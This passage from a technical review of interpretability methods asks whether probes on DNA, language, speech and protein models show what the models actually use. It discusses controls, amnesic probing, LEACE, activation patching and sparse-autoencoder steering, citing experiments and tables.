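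The remainder reflects more than order. A coordinate that is high only when two particular 6-mers both occur depends entirely on composition, but a linear regression can't fully predict it. The remainder also contains whatever the regression failed to learn from limited data, and one dataset has only 1,017 sequences for fitting 4,096 weights per coordinate. Averaging over coordinates is also a problem because a coordinate that barely varies counts as much as one that varies widely.

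Combining the decomposition with the shuffles gives firmer evidence. A probe on NTv3's remainder lost 0.083 after shuffling and retraining, so the remainder contains at least some useful information about order.

### The letters themselves as a baseline

Counts are a weak baseline for any task that depends on order. Tang and colleagues used a stronger baseline, one-hot encoding, which represents each DNA letter with four numbers. A 230-letter sequence becomes 920 numbers that preserve every position but contain no knowledge of biology.

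They trained convolutional networks on this encoding and on the token vectors of four frozen models: Nucleotide Transformer, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and a version of the convolutional model GPN that they had pretrained on the human genome. The tasks included predicting how strongly a sequence activates a gene in a given cell type, where transcription factors bind, and how often cells include a stretch of RNA when splicing.

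On gene activation, the network trained on DNA letters beat every network trained on a model's vectors, except the one trained on GPN's. It was also modestly better on average at predicting transcription factor binding, and mostly better at predicting splicing. GPN's vectors had a slight advantage on a small dataset of about 11,000 sequences, where learning from the letters alone is harder.

Sequence composition explained much of the simpler probes' performance. For ten transcription factors, Tang and colleagues trained an MLP on Nucleotide Transformer's summary token and another on the 16 dinucleotide frequencies. The two did about equally well, except on CTCF, a protein that helps organize how DNA folds.

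They also used the networks trained on gene activation to predict the effects of single-letter mutations. The table gives correlations with the measured effects in two human cell lines.

| Input to the convolutional network | HepG2 | K562 |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot letters | 0.324 | 0.365 |
| Nucleotide Transformer's vectors | 0.185 | 0.198 |
| GPN's vectors | 0.332 | 0.437 |
| Sei's vectors | 0.579 | 0.701 |

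Sei's developers trained it on 21,907 sets of experimental data about proteins and chemical marks on DNA, rather than as a language model. Its high scores show that a convolutional network can use frozen vectors well when they hold relevant information, so a general weakness of the method doesn't explain Nucleotide Transformer's low scores. However, the comparison covers only mutations from three regulatory elements in HepG2 and one in K562, and Sei's training data may overlap with the test data.

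The networks were not perfectly matched. To handle GPN's 512-dimensional vectors, the network for gene activation needs an additional layer and about 369,000 weights before its first pooling step, compared with about 5,500 for one-hot letters. GPN's vectors rarely did better than one-hot letters, which is more striking given their larger network.

Nucleotide Transformer may also have been at a disadvantage because it has roughly one vector for every six letters. A filter seven positions wide therefore covers about 42 letters instead of 7 and can't locate a motif as precisely. Tang and colleagues doubt that token length explains why GPN and HyenaDNA, which use single letters, did relatively well. They cite Evo 2 as a related model with longer tokens, but Evo 2 also uses single letters, so token length could still be the explanation.

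### How large should the control be?

A frozen model's token vectors very likely preserve the input letters, so a large head can learn the task from the labels much as it would from one-hot DNA. To find out how much the frozen model contributed, a researcher has to train an equally large network on one-hot DNA as a control. If the control is too small, the researcher will credit the frozen model with what the head learned.

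Patel and colleagues collected regions of DNA that are accessible to proteins in only one of five human cell lines, and trained classifiers to identify that cell line. Their probes were convolutional networks trained on the final-layer vectors of six frozen models. For comparison, they trained two networks directly on the DNA letters. The smaller one resembled the probe but had an additional layer, and the larger one was based on ChromBPNet, a specialized model of DNA accessibility.

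| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on HyenaDNA | 0.587 |
| Probe on Nucleotide Transformer | 0.420 |
| Probes on the other four models | 0.281 to 0.383 |
| Small network on letters | 0.474 |
| Larger network on letters | 0.667 |

The probe on HyenaDNA's vectors scores 11 points above the small network and 8 points below the larger one. The small network is the better control because its capacity is similar to the probe's, so HyenaDNA did supply information that a head of this size could not extract from the raw sequence. The larger network shows that enough labels and a better architecture can more than replace that contribution. The small network outperformed the probes on the other five models.

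In an easier task, the classifiers separated 2.3 million regulatory elements from shuffled copies with the same dinucleotide counts. The probes scored between 0.726 and 0.887, and the small network scored 0.846. Only the probe on GENA-LM, a masked-token model, clearly beat the small network. The shuffles don't preserve the counts of longer strings such as 6-mers, so a classifier that only counts those strings could also do well.

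A probe on Caduceus's final-layer vectors did not fully recover what the model had computed about real regulatory DNA. Without any labels, the model assigned a higher probability to the real element than to its shuffled copy in 97.1% of pairs, while the probe reached 89.6%.

The probes did far worse at predicting how genetic variants change accessibility. In one set of variants, their correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.021 to 0.030, while ChromBPNet's reached 0.671. This comparison is better evidence of practical value than of what the vectors contain, because ChromBPNet is a much more specialized network and the test included no small counterpart to it.

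### The case for the frozen vectors

Feng and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion from the datasets that Civale and colleagues later used. They trained a random forest on averaged vectors from each of five models, without fine-tuning the models, and all five had an AUC above 0.8 on most human tasks. They also trained a small convolutional network on the DNA letters. Several models outperformed it on human promoters and most of the yeast histone datasets, but the network usually did better on tasks involving several species and on other chemical marks. The network could use the order of the letters directly, whereas the forest received only one averaged vector per sequence.

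The readout also affects these comparisons. In Feng and colleagues' tests, using the mean instead of the summary token raised the average AUC by 1.4% for GROVER, another masked-token model, and by 8.7% for HyenaDNA. Civale and colleagues got better results from two of their weaker models by changing the readout. DNABERT-2's average MCC rose from 0.428 to 0.463 with the summary token, on slightly fewer datasets, and Evo 2's rose from 0.245 to 0.295 with the maximum. Both models still scored below the 6-mers.

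Beating a small convolutional network doesn't show that a model captures more than sequence composition, though. On promoters from the HUVEC cell line, the network was a weaker baseline than k-mer counts. Four of Feng and colleagues' models beat the network there, but in Civale and colleagues' results, the best k-mer counts reached an MCC of 0.906, between DNABERT-2 (0.901) and NTv3 (0.911).

The strongest evidence that frozen vectors capture more than sequence composition comes from splice sites. NTv3 scored 0.782 on donor sites and 0.790 on acceptor sites, compared with 0.462 and 0.453 for the best counts. Averaging the vectors removes the position of each token, so NTv3 must already have made the vectors around real splice sites different from the rest. Counts did better at sorting coronavirus sequences by variant, scoring 0.694 to NTv3's 0.427.

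Other models may also do better on splice sites than the comparison with counts suggests. In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, DNABERT-2 has an AUC of 0.906 on donor sites, which corresponds to an MCC of about 0.65 if the classes are balanced and the scores are roughly normally distributed. That would be well above the MCC for counts, but Civale and colleagues list 0.384 for DNABERT-2, which is below it. Both groups used averaged vectors and a random forest, so the difference is unexplained, and it is too early to conclude that DNABERT-2's vectors capture only composition here.

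NTv3's splice result still lacks the control that both Tang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues used. That control matters because small convolutional networks can learn splice sites well from the DNA letters alone. Feng and colleagues trained their network on these 57 datasets but did not include NTv3. A direct test would be to train the same convolutional head separately on NTv3's token vectors, an untrained copy's token vectors, and the DNA letters.

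## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Even if further controls confirmed that pretraining gave NTv3's vectors their information about splice sites, NTv3 might not use that information when it predicts hidden letters. Two models could have identical layers up to some point, where the next layer in one uses a coordinate that marks splice sites and the next layer in the other multiplies that coordinate by zero. Any probe attached before that point would score the same on both models, because it would get the same vectors and labels. Making the probe larger or smaller changes what it can read from the vectors, but it still receives nothing that the later layers compute, so no choice of probe capacity can show whether a model uses a property.

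### A property that could not help

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether probes also find properties that don't help a model do its task. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a model choose between the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject, or every direct object, is singular. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of the full collection.

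They then froze the models and trained the MLP probe with 200 hidden units on the sentence vectors. The table gives the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network with averaged vectors. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Model trained on varied sentences | Model trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

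Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the vectors started from random values instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for a model trained on the full collection. Even then, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1%, compared with 63.8% for varied sentences).

The experiment doesn't establish that the models trained on varied sentences used tense, because the probe's score would be the same whether or not they did. Perhaps neither kind of model used it.

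In a simpler test, a network had to determine whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still identified the strings containing a c well above chance. This held for probes with one or two layers and 10 to 1,000 units, and larger probes were not reliably more accurate. The size of the network had more effect. With fewer units, it did its own task equally well, but probes detected the c less often, perhaps because the network had less room for irrelevant details.

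### Predicting the vectors from the properties

Probe scores are also a poor measure of how much of a representation a property accounts for. In wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These are different tasks with different numbers of classes, so the scores don't show that speaker identity accounts for more of the representation.

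Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's vectors from known properties, such as the speaker, the speech sounds, acoustic measurements, grammar and word meanings. To measure what one property contributes, they leave it out and fit the regression again:

contribution = unexplained variance without the property − unexplained variance with all properties

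By this measure, speech sounds contribute more than the speaker does in every layer. The two kinds of probe differ most on fine-tuned models. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech, an ordinary probe still identifies speakers above chance, but speaker identity explains hardly any of the variance. In a version fine-tuned to recognize speakers, the same is true of speech sounds.

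The contributions depend partly on how researchers encode each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word features from 100 numbers to 25, the features kept only about 57% of their contribution. The method's advantage over conditional probing is that it controls for several correlated properties at once and puts them on a common scale. But it is still observational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. A property that explains a lot of variance may have no effect on the output, and one that explains little can decide the output if a later layer gives it a large weight.

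### Deleting what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting a property and measuring how much worse the model does its own task:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions it uses. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (h · w)w, which has no component along w.
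3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the final vectors to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
5. Start again from the original vectors, remove equally many random directions and compare.

They applied this to the final layer of BERT, where the only remaining step is to predict a word. BERT could see the word in its input, so it normally predicted it correctly 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

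| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
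| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of accessible information that a model doesn't need in its final layer. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase far more often than guessing would, yet deleting this information from BERT's final layer did not hurt word prediction. When BERT had to fill in a masked word, deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers slightly lowered its accuracy.

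Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. The rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.87. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it rests on six properties and on raw accuracies. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy but beats always guessing the most common class by only 7 points. Subtracting the share of the most common class from each accuracy raises the rank correlation with the drop in word prediction to 0.77. The drop is also a doubtful measure of importance, since it ranks the six properties in the same order as the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that removing different numbers of directions makes the properties hard to compare.

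### Side effects

Removing 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment and compares the original procedure with two that remove fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other classes to the average vector of that class. LEACE, which provably leaves no linear information about the property, also removed one direction per class here. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy in percent, with the accuracy after random removal in brackets.

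| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated removal | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With repeated removal, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses those two properties. The gentler methods do provide such evidence, though the effects are much smaller. For grammatical relations, accuracy falls by 7 to 15 points instead of 85, which suggests that most of the original drop came from damage to other information.

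The effects also vary by part of speech. After mean projection for coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on verbs. BERT seems to rely on part of speech mainly for small grammatical words.

Even a precise method removes whatever is correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored accuracy to about 97% after either of the gentler methods. This check can't rule out side effects completely, because a retrained layer may use the labels to make up for other damage.

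Later layers can also undo a deletion. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The later layers had probably recomputed the part of speech from other information about the word. The model may therefore still depend on a property even if deleting it barely changes the output.

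### Fitting the probe again

A model can still use a property after the one direction that a probe found is removed, because other directions may encode it too. Many studies remove only that direction and, if the output doesn't change, conclude that the model doesn't need the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a vector stores a label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate, and so can the model.

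Jiang trained five kinds of small network, including transformers, Mamba and older recurrent networks, on three tasks. In parity, the network must output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S₃, it must output the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects. In Dyck, it must output how deeply the brackets are nested at each point. The probes predicted the same labels the networks had to output, so the networks needed this information at the layer just before the output.

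Removing one direction left the information almost intact. For a transformer on Dyck, a new probe had an accuracy of 1.000 both before and after the removal. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, it changed by no more than 0.02.

Jiang then used the repeated procedure from amnesic probing to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On Parity and S₃, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when a single direction was removed. With repeated removal, they lost 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, compared with at most 3.9% when random directions were removed. The gap between single and repeated removal may be smaller than this, since an appendix lists single-direction losses on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer.

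Jiang's larger removals don't always meet the paper's own standard. With 100 directions removed from one kind of recurrent network, a new probe still predicted parity with 86% accuracy, so the network's failure doesn't show that it needed what was removed. New probes fell to chance within the limit in every run for only three of the ten combinations of network and task. The most convincing result is for Mamba-2 on Parity. With about 66 directions removed, a new probe was right 51.7% of the time, and the network lost 97% of its accuracy above chance. Removing random directions didn't lower the network's accuracy.

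In the last layer of one Mamba run on Parity, a new probe was near chance after 23 directions were removed, yet the network still solved the task. Jiang concludes that no linear probe could read the parity there. But little more than a linear output step follows that layer, so the new probe may have missed a direction that the output step was using.

The layer where a probe does best is a poor guide to where the model depends on the information. In Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on Dyck, the probe did best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In BERT with masked words, coarse parts of speech were easiest to read in the last layers, but deleting that information did some of the most damage around layer 3.

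### Swapping vectors between inputs

A researcher can also replace information with that from another input instead of deleting it. *PatchLens* (2026) explains this method, called activation patching, with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and saves the vectors from the first. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and one token with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that vector was enough to change it.

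Jiang measures the shift as

recovery = (patched score − original score) / (donor score − original score)

where each score is the one the model gives to the donor input's answer. A recovery of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the swap had the full effect. On Parity, swapping one vector in the second-to-last layer of a fine-tuned Mamba-130M gave a recovery of 0.975. Removing any single probe direction from that layer had done almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because a swap replaces every copy of the information in that vector at once.

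A swap replaces the whole vector, so it tests a particular property only if the two inputs differ in little else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other difficulties. The inserted vector may not fit its new context, which puts the model in a state that never occurs normally. Several parts of the model may do the same job, so changing one has no visible effect. The book recommends combining swaps with deletions and with control swaps of unrelated vectors.

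### Turning helices into hairpins

In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) combined swaps with probe directions in the structure predictors ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Like OpenFold's, ESMFold's folding trunk has 48 blocks and keeps a vector for each pair of residues. It also keeps a vector for each residue, and a final module turns both kinds of vector into a three-dimensional structure.

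The experiments used two common protein shapes. In a hairpin, two strands run side by side in opposite directions, joined by a short loop. In the other shape, the loop joins two helices. Lu and colleagues took vectors from a 15- to 20-residue donor region with one shape and inserted them into the model's computation for a protein with the other. Replacing both kinds of vector in every block produced the donor's shape in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

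They repeated the successful cases with a swap in only one block. Swapping residue vectors worked best at the very start, in up to about 40% of cases, and rarely worked after the first eight blocks. Swapping pair vectors began to work around block 25 and was most effective near block 35 in ESMFold and OpenFold. The trunk seems to copy information about the residues into the pair vectors early, then compute the shape from the pair vectors.

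To identify this information, Lu and colleagues looked at electric charge, which helps hold real hairpins together when the facing residues have opposite charges. They subtracted the average vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones, and the resulting direction separated the two groups well in every part of the trunk. They then added this direction to one helix and subtracted it from the other, which made the two look oppositely charged. Hairpins formed in all three models, but mainly when they made the change in early blocks. Charge is therefore accessible throughout the trunk, but changing it affects the predicted shape mostly near the beginning, which a probe alone could not have revealed.

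As a check, they gave the two strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 angstroms apart. A disturbance unrelated to charge would be unlikely to push strands apart in one case and pull helices together in the other.

Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the pair vectors to predict the distance between two residues. In late blocks it explained about 90% of the variance. Moving the pair vectors along the probe's direction, toward the distance typical of a hairpin, also produced hairpins, mostly when the change was made in middle and late blocks. In this case, the probe did well in roughly the same blocks where the change had an effect.

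These experiments are good evidence that the later computation responds to charge and distance, but weaker evidence about how the models fold ordinary proteins. The change in distance was 20 standard deviations, far beyond normal variation. The models gave low confidence scores to the structures that the swaps produced, and some of the changed structures had overlapping atoms or broken chains. Lu and colleagues also failed to find amino acid sequences that would fold into the swapped structures.

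The results also concern ESMFold's folding trunk, which learned from known structures, rather than ESM-2, the frozen language model that feeds it. Swaps in the encoder, before the trunk, worked much less well. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) intervenes closer to the language model by changing the vectors of ESM-2's layer 36 and passing them to ESMFold.

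### A readable feature that does not steer

Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, directly changed the vectors of a protein language model. Their main model, p-IgGen, generates antibody sequences from left to right. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its vectors. This network rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher can add more of it while the model generates a sequence.

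A linear probe on the features identified the J gene, one of several gene segments that cells join to make an antibody, with an average F1 score of 0.93. But adding the features that best predicted one J gene, IGHJ4, did not reliably make the model generate more antibodies with that gene. Haque and colleagues found that some of these features only mark positions that vary little between antibodies. The features were active mainly near the end of the antibody chain, in the part that the J gene encodes, so they may record a J gene that the model has already selected.

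Haque and colleagues had more success with a second kind of autoencoder, which learns its features in order from broad to specific. Adding more of one feature steadily increased the share of sequences with IGHJ4 (a correlation of 0.94 between strength and share), and adding more of another steadily reduced it (−0.98). These correlations don't measure how large the effect was. The features were active over more of the sequence. The two autoencoders also differed in size and training data, so the ordering may not be the only reason the second worked better.

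p-IgGen may still use information about the J gene, despite the failed attempt. That information may be spread over many features, in which case adding one of them would have little effect, much as removing one direction had little effect in Jiang's networks.

Comparable experiments on DNA language models seem to be rare. Datta and colleagues mutated single nucleotides in the input sequence and measured the probe's response, which does not test what the model itself uses. One could test NTv3 directly by using mean projection to remove the difference between splice sites and other GT and AG pairs, then measuring how well the model predicts hidden letters nearby. If its predictions got worse near splice sites but not elsewhere, and removing random directions had no such effect, the model would probably be using the information. If nothing changed, a new probe on the later layers could show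 whether those layers had recovered the information.
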